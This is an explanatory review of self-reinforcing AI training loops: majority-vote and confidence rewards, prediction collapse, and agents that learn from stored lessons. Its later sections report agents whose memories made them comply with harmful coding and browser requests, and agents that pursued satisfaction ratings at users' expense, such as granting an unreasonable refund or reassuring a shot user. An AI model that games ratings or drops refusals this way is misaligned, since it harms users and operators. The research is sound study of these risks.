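Model judges also tend to favor their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that the more accurately a model recognizes its own text, the more strongly it prefers that text. In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from the same model, so a uniform bonus for its own work wouldn't change their ranking. But Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found, also in 2024, that judges favor text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it. This preference can change the ranking, because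 it makes the grade act partly like a reward for the probability of the whole answer. Training on that grade would make the favored phrasing even more probable.

Evidence on repeated rounds of training is weaker than evidence on the biases themselves. *CREAM*, a 2024 paper on self-rewarding models, reports that the gains can shrink after several rounds in models with about seven billion weights, and tentatively attributes this to bias building up in the grades. Researchers could test this directly by giving the judge the same pairs of equally good answers after every round, one long and one short, and recording how often it picks the long one.

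### Sharpening what the model already knows

A common objection to the early gains is that the model learns nothing new and only becomes more likely to give answers it already favored, which researchers call sharpening. In a simplified model that Zhang and colleagues use in one proof, each update multiplies a text's probability p by e^(η·reward), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward is log p and differences in length are ignored, the new probability is proportional to p^(1+η), and each further update raises the exponent again.

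Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Squaring and rescaling these gives 66, 24 and 11 percent, and raising them to the eighth power instead gives 98, 2 and less than 0.1 percent. This last change almost doubles accuracy on the question if the favorite is correct, but if the second answer is correct, the model almost stops giving it. Accuracy over many questions therefore levels off at the share of questions for which the model's initial favorite is right.

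This accounts for early gains and a ceiling, but not for a fall below the starting level. The fall may happen because the reward applies to whole texts, and many texts can lead to the same answer. The reward favors the most probable single text, even when that text is wrong and most of the model's attempts are right. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer through six different solutions, each with a probability of 10 percent, and a wrong answer through one short text with a probability of 40 percent. Squaring these probabilities gives the six solutions a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the wrong text a weight of 0.16, so the correct answer falls from 60 to 27 percent.

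Sharper choices between tokens also can't fully explain the benchmark gains. Zhao and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so making that token even more probable doesn't change the answer. Training must have changed which token was most probable at some points, for example where the model should put its result in the required format.

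Rahman and colleagues found evidence on both sides, though they trained the model with correct answers. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on eight problems, its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 29.7 points with one attempt per problem. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose by only 2.6 points, as one would expect if the model could already produce most of the solutions. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the gains were 7.3 points with one attempt and 16.7 with 16, so the model began to solve some that it had rarely or never solved in 16 attempts.

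Rewarding correct answers can make a rare correct solution common, but rewarding confidence does so only if the model is also unusually confident in that solution. Training on confidence therefore gains less over time from making the model's preferred answers more likely, while still favoring text that is easy to predict.

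## What happens when a language model rewards its own majority answer?

A model might write one wrong solution 40 percent of the time and split the other 60 percent among six less probable solutions that all reach the correct answer. A reward for confidence can favor the wrong solution because it is the most probable single text. A majority vote counts final answers instead of texts, so the correct answer wins. On a single question, a majority-vote reward misleads training only if the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

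### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and measured their accuracy on the same questions. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, rewards solutions that agree with the model's most frequent answer. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions to determine that answer, and GRPO trains it on 32 of them. The updated model then writes the solutions for the next round of voting.

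The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. AMC is a mathematics competition, like AIME, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

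Rewarding a language model for matching its own majority answer can make its majority answers more accurate. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 went from 66.4 to 85.2 percent correct, so many questions must have gained a correct majority that they lacked at first. The model therefore did more than learn to give its original majority answer on the first try, which alone would probably have improved its single attempts, since a majority of 64 answers is usually more accurate than one.

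### One question with a wrong favorite

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 60 percent of the time. In a typical group of ten, six answers are wrong and get a reward of 1, while the four correct ones get 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 gives each wrong answer a score of +0.4 and each correct one −0.6.

The wrong answer's lead in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, starts at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a share f of the group gives the majority answer, one update shifts the log-odds toward that answer by 2f(1 − f) times the step size. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes the updates larger but doesn't reverse them.) With a large step size of 1, the first update adds 0.48. If every later group also splits exactly as expected, the wrong answer's probability rises as follows.

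| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong answer, in percent | 60 | 71 | 79 | 84 | 87 | 89 |

It passes 95 percent at the eleventh update. The updates shrink as agreement grows, and they stop once all ten answers agree, because no answer then scores above the average.

Real groups vary, so an unlikely early vote can change the result. If a coin toss settles ties, the correct answer wins the first vote in about 27 percent of groups of ten. If it wins by six to four, the wrong answer's lead drops from 0.41 to −0.07. The correct answer then has a probability of 52 percent, and the loop starts to reinforce it. Once the wrong answer has reached 89 percent, the correct one wins a vote only about once in 900 groups.

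### A race that ends early

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often such an upset happens. If each answer has its own adjustable score and two answers are close at the start, then for small steps

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > g / (s√η)).

Here g is the leader's initial lead in log-odds, η is the step size, and Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The constant s measures how much the votes vary by chance, and it depends on the group size and the other answers. The runner-up wins if its early luck in the votes outweighs the leader's initial lead. Larger steps help the runner-up because each lucky vote counts for more.

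With two answers and groups of eight, the formulas give an s of about 0.49. At a step size of 0.1, which was the median in the main experiment, a runner-up that starts at 48 percent wins about 30 percent of the time. One that starts at 45 percent wins about 10 percent of the time, and one that starts at 40 percent wins less than 1 percent of the time. If the step size is cut to a quarter, the runner-up that starts at 48 percent wins about 15 percent of the time instead of 30. A lower learning rate therefore makes the initial favorite more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

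The formula needs a correction for real networks, where all answers depend on the same weights. An update that lowers the probability of a trailing answer can also change the probabilities of the two leading answers, possibly by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues measure these side effects before training and add the expected shift to g. Without the correction, the formula fits the results only if the step size is multiplied by 12 to 40.

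Researchers tested the theory on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using three models with roughly one to seven billion weights. Each run trained a model on one question until one of the answer letters reached a probability of 95 percent. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the most likely answer before training was wrong and the second most likely was correct on 113 of 500 questions. On those questions, the model's answer would have been corrected if the second choice had overtaken the first.

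Before training, the researchers simulated each run from its measured starting point and used the simulations as forecasts. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to the actual outcomes, using the leading answer's initial margin, the highest probability and the entropy. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In one group of 2,002 runs, the advance forecasts scored 0.149 and the fitted model about 0.224. The forecasts also scored better with the other language models and training settings. The fitted model may have done worse, despite being fitted to the outcomes, because it did not account for the side effects.

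The forecasts were better at ranking runs by the chance of an upset than at giving exact probabilities. They tended to be too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest.

Other runs trained the model on up to 64 questions together for 300 steps. In 1,792 cases, a letter reached 95 percent and no other letter overtook it afterwards. This is strong evidence of lock-in for single-letter answers. Hwang and colleagues didn't test written solutions, where many different texts can lead to the same answer, and their training had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Their formula also applies only when two letters lead. When three or more letters start close together, a third one can win, and predicting the result requires the full simulation.

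### A model that answers "1" to everything

If the model locks in an answer to each question separately, its answers still differ from question to question, even if many are wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that with longer training, the model can lose even this variation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 questions per step, sampled 32 answers to each, and rewarded answers that matched the majority. Otherwise identical runs used the true answers instead. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which was in the training data.

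Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each of three training sets. Rewarding majority answers worked about as well as rewarding true answers when the model trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or on 919 older AIME problems. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent words and the number 1.

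In prediction collapse, a model gives the same answer, such as "1", to every problem, and it earns the highest possible reward because it always agrees with itself. When accuracy fell, the reward and the distance from the original model suddenly rose. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after more than two passes through the MATH problems.

One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had trained on every question once. Lock-in on individual questions therefore can't explain the decline. Training on some questions must have changed the model's answers to others.

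When Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority votes from the original model and kept those labels fixed, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. This suggests that the constantly changing labels are a cause of the collapse. The model also did not collapse in three passes when they trained it only on the third of DAPO with the strongest initial majorities, though they say it still could with more training.

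The researchers also trained the model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. For nearly every question, it settled on a single response, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few questions, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them, and the reward then stops changing the weights.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The influence of questions on each other can also help. Each question in a batch produces a gradient, a list of proposed changes to all the weights, and the update is the sum of these gradients. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output for that question. The rest comes from the other questions, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question.

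The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors point the same way. Suppose each of 256 questions contributes a correct gradient of length 1, and these gradients share a component of 0.15 in a common direction, which roughly matches the similarity that Wilson and colleagues measured. The shared components add up to about 38. If 76 questions have wrong labels, and each adds an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors partly cancel and their sum has a length of about √76, or 9. The sum would be 76 if the errors all pointed the same way.

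Wilson and colleagues compared the updates produced by rewarding the majority answer and the true answer on the same sampled solutions. For all five models they measured, they estimated that the cosine between the two updates in a very large batch would be 1, within the margin of error. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. They estimated that the vote-based update still made the correct answer more likely for 82 percent of those questions.

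They then deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing a random 20 percent did not change the update's expected direction. When they instead chose the 20 percent by a shared rule based on solution length, the cosine between the update and the correct direction fell to 0.29. Reversing 31 percent by this rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A self-certainty reward, which favors confident text on every question, had a cosine of 0.90.

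The improvement also appeared on problems outside the training set. The original Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 problems in the hardest level of MATH500. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as one would expect from drawing new samples alone. The majority answer went from correct to wrong on about three of the other 68 problems.

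Rewards based on true answers still improved the model more than rewards based on its own majority votes. On all of MATH500, the accuracy of its majority answers rose from 74.7 percent to 84.5 percent with true answers and to 77.2 percent with votes. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, from the Qwen family, whose members sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

The comparison of directions is also incomplete, because Wilson and colleagues left out questions where every sampled solution was wrong. On those questions, scoring against the true answers produces no update to compare with, but a majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. The close match therefore applies to questions the model sometimes gets right, and is weaker evidence about a test that is far too hard for it.

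### When every question pulls the same way

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how errors that cancel at first can later push in the same direction. In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, A and B. Each question has a parameter that affects only that question, and a shared parameter moves all questions toward A or all toward B. In a language model, the shared parameter could stand for a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

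With groups of three answers, a question whose favorite has probability p pushes toward that favorite with an average strength of

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose a model favors A by 60 to 40 on half the questions and favors B by the same margin on the other half. Each question pushes the shared parameter toward its majority answer with a strength of 0.048, so the pushes cancel. Now a few chance votes move every question toward A by 0.1 in log-odds. The model becomes more confident on the questions where it favors A, and their push grows to 0.058. It becomes less confident on the others, and their push falls to 0.037. The shared parameter moves further toward A, which widens the difference again.

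The opposite happens when the model is already confident. If the favorites start at 90 percent, then after the same shift, the questions that favor A push with a strength of 0.068 and those that favor B with 0.076, so the shared parameter moves back. The change from growth to recovery comes at about 79 percent. Training also makes the model more confident on each question, which eventually stops the shift from growing, so the outcome depends on whether the shift or the confidence grows faster.

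More questions make collapse more likely. If the number of questions doubles, training reaches each one half as often, so each stays undecided for twice as long, while every batch still pushes the shared parameter. In one set of simulations, with favorites at 62 percent and four in five of them correct, the threshold was about 540 questions. Accuracy stayed near 80 percent below the threshold, but above it accuracy fell to 50 percent while agreement rose to 99.9 percent. The threshold ranged from 60 to 5,750 questions when Ding varied how strongly the shared parameter affected each answer, so no single number of questions is safe for every model.

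Language models show a similar pattern. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that small data sets prevented collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. According to Ding, their training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

Ding also trained a small transformer to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. One version of the network could not move all questions toward the same answer, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run did collapse. These results support the proposed cause, but the theory forecast collapse poorly from the initial network. For one network, it put almost no questions in the danger zone, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

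Experiments by Hwang and colleagues provide some evidence about pretrained language models, which Ding did not test. When they trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions together, the initial favorite won on 68 percent of the questions, compared with 83 percent when they trained on each question separately. The answers also shifted toward certain letters, much as the simulations had predicted. Sharing weights therefore changed many results but didn't drive every answer to the same letter.

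Wilson and colleagues find that errors cancel better with more questions in each batch, while Ding finds that more questions in the whole training set lead to collapse. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because batch size and training set size are different quantities. In Ding's simulations, a batch 16 times as large only about doubled the threshold.

### What decides the outcome

Starting accuracy matters, but two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how often their majority (most common) answer is correct. Suppose one model answers each question correctly in 40 percent of its attempts and spreads its errors over many different answers. Its majority answer is then correct on every question. A second model always solves 40 percent of the questions and never solves the rest, so its majority answer is wrong on 60 percent of the questions.

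*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, where almost all of its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among its answers rose to nearly 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero. He et al. compared several rewards based on a model's own output, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended more on the starting model than on the method or settings.

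The model trained on DAPO improved for hundreds of steps and then collapsed, so a good start doesn't prevent collapse. The outcome also depends on how similar the model's errors are, which can change during training. Errors from a misconception that affects many questions don't cancel out the way unrelated arithmetic mistakes largely do. Once a model has begun to answer "1" to every question, its errors are as similar as they can be.

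Even a small common error has more time to build up in a longer run. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps of 256 questions, or 5,120 in total. The DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and settings differ, but the shorter run may have ended before a collapse.

That run showed early signs of trouble. The program could extract a final answer from 84 percent of the solutions at step 8 but only 75 percent at step 20, and the entropy of the model's output rose sharply after step 15. The errors in successive updates were also slightly alike, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they added up a little faster than unrelated errors would.

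The same caution applies to the stable run on 919 AIME problems. Ten passes through that set take only about 570 steps, which is roughly when accuracy on DAPO peaked.

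## What happens when an agent keeps learning from its own past work?

Majority-vote training changes a model's weights. An agent can also learn with fixed weights, by writing notes on finished tasks and reading them before later ones. A mistaken note can affect the next task, and the agent's notes on that task may repeat the mistake.

### A memory outside the weights

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the loop in these steps:

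1. The agent works on a task, which leaves a record of its actions and some feedback.
2. It condenses the record and the feedback into a short lesson and stores it.
3. When a new task x arrives, the system retrieves a few stored lessons that seem relevant, M(x).
4. The model reads the lessons together with the task and produces the output y = π([x; M(x)]). The model π is the same as before, but M changes.
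5. The new result goes through steps 1 and 2 in turn.

The agent relies on its own judgment mainly in step 2. In ReasoningBank, one of the two memory systems in the study, the agent evaluates its own performance after each task and chooses what to store. If it wrongly concludes that a task went well, it stores the failed approach as one to reuse. It gets ground truth only when something outside the model reveals the result, such as a program crash or a user complaint.

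A lesson that was right when the agent stored it can also do harm later. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens when an agent reuses something outside the conditions where it was valid. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool that removes names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

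### Where memory helps

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report some of the clearest gains. Their method, ACE, uses one model in three roles: it attempts the task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and adds them to a growing set of notes. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday software such as email, in which the agent writes code to carry out requests. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it could see whether its code ran.

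The average score was 42.4 percent without notes, 56.1 percent with notes that ACE wrote during the test, and 59.5 percent when the agent started with notes from separate practice tasks. These averages cover the whole sequence, including early tasks for which the agent had few notes. The notes helped over the run, but we can't tell from the averages whether the benefit was still growing at the end.

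Results were mixed on two financial tests, where running a program could not reveal errors. FiNER involves labeling terms in company reports, and Formula involves calculations. The table shows the percent accuracy of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that also keeps notes.

| Notes | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers as feedback | 76.7 | 76.5 |
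| ACE, without them | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with correct answers | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without them | 68.3 | 62.5 |

Each method answered the same questions in the same order with and without access to the correct answers, so the difference between its two scores comes mainly from the feedback. Without the correct answers, three of the four scores fell below the model's score without notes. This is fairly direct evidence that lessons based on a model's own judgment can be worse than no lessons. But ACE did well on Formula either way, so self-judged lessons don't always hurt.

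When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted ACE's lessons, it still outperformed the model without notes unless every update was harmful.

### When an agent rewrites its own instructions

Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite all of its notes after each task. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the same agent scored with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

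The run is a single case, but the risk follows from the design. The model has to reproduce everything worth keeping at every step, and whatever it leaves out is missing from the text it rewrites next. Generative models lose rare cases in a similar way, but gradually, over generations of training, whereas this run lost more than 99 percent of the text in one step.

ACE avoids full rewrites by storing lessons as separate numbered entries. The model proposes additions and changes, an ordinary program merges them, and another step removes near-duplicates. Each entry includes counts of how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. Keeping entries separate prevents one careless summary from erasing the rest, but a wrong entry can stay, and the same model writes and marks the entries.

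### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Memory can make an agent less safe even when it improves the agent's work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds on 50 software-repair tasks. They then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these strategies in its prompt.

The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which the agent produced the harmful result, rose from 0.6 percent (one request) to 20.6 percent (33 requests). With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor fully complied with the remaining quarter of requests, presumably because some of its code was incomplete or irrelevant.

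Besides adding the strategies, the new prompt was much longer than the original single sentence and encouraged the agent to use past experience to complete its task. The result combines the effects of the strategies, the added text and that encouragement. The memory also stayed fixed during the safety test, so the test measured the effect of reusing strategies but not whether errors build on one another as the memory updates.

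The same researchers found a similar effect when software optimized an agent's workflow (the sequence of steps it follows) for success on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them. In one example, it chose a working malicious program over a harmless simulation because the working version was more detailed.

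Zhao and colleagues tested whether benign experience alone can cause such a decline. Seven models used lessons from 812 ordinary web tasks and then received 100 harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. The attack success rate rose for all seven, including from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also rose for every model on two other safety tests.

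In one prompt from the household tests, the agent is asked to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The three lessons it retrieves are to focus on the objects the task requires, to find an object before using it, and to accept unnecessary steps if the main task succeeds. These lessons aren't harmful, but they only cover how to finish a task, not when to refuse one.

Part of the measured decline occurs because the agent becomes more competent. Annotators examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, they attributed 18 to 39 percent of these cases, depending on the model, mainly to lessons that helped the agent write its plan in a valid format. In those cases, the agent may have been safe earlier only because it couldn't do the task.

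### Added text or accumulated error?

Any long addition to a prompt might distract a model from its safety rules. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and expanded the general instructions by the same average length. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the five models they compared.

| Test | No memory | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
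| Harmful browser requests | 41.2 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Hazardous household tasks | 23.3 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the lessons is the more likely cause. But those instructions contained clarifications and constraints, not examples of completed tasks. Practical tips written by a human might lower safety just as much. To isolate the effect of the agent's own judgment, researchers would need to compare its lessons with equally practical lessons from another source.

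When agents kept adding lessons as they worked, the attack success rate rose early and then leveled off, and no model returned to its original safety level. This pattern could have arisen without errors accumulating. The agents retrieved only three lessons at a time, however many they had stored, so most of the effect could appear as soon as they had three relevant ones. Retrieving more lessons at once also made the agents less safe.

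A longer run gives weak evidence that unsafe behavior builds up slowly. As Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 steps of benign tasks, its attack success rate on 657 test cases rose from about 52 to just over 55 percent, an increase of roughly 20 unsafe responses in one model. A second run that stopped adding lessons after the first 50 tasks would help show whether the later lessons caused the increase.

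Deployed agents also receive harmful requests, and their responses to these can enter memory too. In another experiment, agents collected lessons from 50 harmful tasks along with the benign ones. When they stored lessons only from tasks they had carried out, safety kept falling. Storing refusals as well largely prevented this decline, but GPT-4o then completed fewer ordinary web tasks, apparently because it imitated the stored refusals and refused too often.

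### Agents that pursue ratings

A customer-service agent may store the rating each response received. Like watch time on a video site, a rating is a real outcome, but it may not measure what the operator wants. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three successful and three unsuccessful past experiences, and the success rate of each possible action. In the customer-service version, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90.

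Leading models often chose the action with the best record at the expense of the user or the business. On average, the seven models made such unsafe choices 71.8 percent of the time with memory and never without it. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the average to 51.4 percent. The same advice lowered the coding agent's attack success rate from 20.6 to 13.1 percent, still far above its original 0.6 percent.

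The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the cases show how agents use a misleading memory but not how often they would develop one. To test the full loop, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and checked the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when safety dropped suddenly. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

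This is a clear example of one early error becoming evidence for repeating it, but it comes from a single simulated run with ten test questions. The source of the ratings is also unclear. The instructions that the paper prints for the simulated rater are about selling a drone, and they require a high score only if the salesperson lies about the product. If the refund test used a similarly biased rater, the loop amplified an error that the researchers had built in.

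### Three rounds with biased feedback

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) explicitly include biased feedback in the test. They gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, then posed three rounds of related questions or tasks. After each round, they added the model's response to its memory. In half the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized safe but inconvenient responses.

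The benchmark has 108 cases that ask for advice and 83 that involve tools such as email. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses in percent, calculated from the results for individual models. (The paper's combined averages differ from these results in three places. Without feedback, it gives 75.2 percent for round 2 and 80.1 for round 3, where the individual results average 79.6 and 79.8. With feedback, it gives 71.6 percent for round 1, where they average 75.4.)

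| Cases | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Advice | Biased | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Tool tasks | None | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Tool tasks | Biased | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

In the advice cases, storing the agent's own answers didn't make later answers less safe on average, but adding biased feedback did. In the tool tasks, unsafe responses became more common even without feedback, probably because the later tasks were harder. When two of the models were tested with no memory, their unsafe responses rose by a similar amount. For Qwen3-32B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 78.3 to 89.2 percent without memory and from 77.1 to 89.2 percent with it.

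Comparing the same round with and without feedback avoids this problem. By round 3, biased feedback had added about 10 points in the advice cases and 6 in the tool tasks. The high starting rates are weak evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers put misleading entries in the memory from the beginning. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the rise would continue.

### Models that write their own training data

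Some systems update their weights using what they have read. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, lists statements that follow from it, and trains on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers compare several such lists and train the model to write lists more like the one that led to the most correct answers.

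After this training, the model answered 47.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passage alone. Training on its own material also worked better than training on material from GPT-4.1. In a second test, a small Llama model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5 percent of attempts, up from 20 percent before it had learned to choose. The researchers used only eight puzzles, which they had selected as solvable, with five attempts at each.

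SEAL differs from training on confidence or votes because it uses correct answers to decide which material to reward. But once the model has learned to write such material, an operator could run the model on new passages that have no questions for checking what it writes. Any false statement the model wrote would then become training data.

Forgetting is a separate problem that can arise even if every statement the model trains on is true. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one SEAL update after another, performance on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse completely. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the problem to SEAL accepting updates without any check, which allows new training to overwrite earlier knowledge.

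### What deleting a memory can undo

People can read an agent's notes more easily than a lesson stored in its weights, which is spread over many numbers. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes memory tools that let a model create, read, update and delete files. An operator can open such a file, find a false statement and remove it without affecting the other entries. Deleting all of the memory restores the original agent exactly, as long as nothing else has changed.

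An operator can also restore an old copy of a model's weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since. Removing only the harmful part of what it learned is harder. Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had become less safe through training on tasks it generated itself. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to only 62.75 percent, which was below its original level.

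Reading the notes helps only if the reader can recognize the harmful ones. The household lessons about finding objects and finishing tasks would probably pass any review, because each is good advice for ordinary work. Models also have trouble recognizing misleading entries. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting their memories and, for advice questions, a web search to check facts. This cut the share of unsafe advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first round from 67 to 19 percent. With biased feedback, though, the share rose to 30 percent by the third round, and most models became less accurate at spotting misleading entries over the rounds.

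Deletion also becomes less effective once other parts of the system have used an entry. Suppose an agent records that a refund earned a high rating, summarizes several such records as a rule, and builds the rule into a tool for handling complaints. Deleting the first record leaves the rule and the tool in place. If the agent has also trained on the summary, the lesson is in its weights too. Deletion also doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already paid. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad entry, or on whether the problem returns when the agent resumes learning.

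## What is known from products that update on live use?

Researchers who study a feedback loop usually let it run continuously, while companies tend to update their AI products in separate steps. Companies also publish little about what a product learned from at each step. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered products whose memory updates automatically, but their models' weights still changed through new releases.

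### What changes after release

New weights usually come with a new version name. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on November 17, 2026. Six days later it began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Each involved new post-training, in which developers train an existing base model further on example answers and rewards. People or existing models write the example answers, but OpenAI doesn't say what share comes from each. It also didn't actively announce the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Outsiders therefore can't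 always tell when a model has changed or how much of its own output it learned from.

No developer of a widely used chatbot appears to have disclosed a model whose weights change continuously. The closest documented cases are two models in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for the model that suggests edits as a programmer types. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes new versions of Cursor's coding agent as often as every five hours. But both models learn in batches, and each version's weights stay fixed until the company replaces it.

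Daily Dose of Data Science dates the Composer account to March 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on November 30. The account therefore doesn't show whether the five-hour cycle was still running at the end of the year.

Other companies sell retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory collects feedback on how an open model performs at a customer's business and retrains the model automatically. Its founders say people stay in control of the training. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature in image-recognition software for factories. Such a feature can reinforce its own errors much more easily if the model supplies the labels than if factory staff do.

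Models that edit their own weights directly are still experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that raised its accuracy on math problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent in its best session. Every session started from the original weights, so neither gains nor errors carried over.

Memory changes more freely. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads past conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT stores about a user. OpenAI began releasing the current version to paying US users on June 4, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026).

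This process also updates entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, it could store a false statement this way, and later answers could build on it. Users can correct a summary of the memory, but they can't see everything the memory contains, according to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide).

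ChatGPT can also retrieve information from saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If a user saves a report that ChatGPT wrote, ChatGPT could then use it as a source for later answers.

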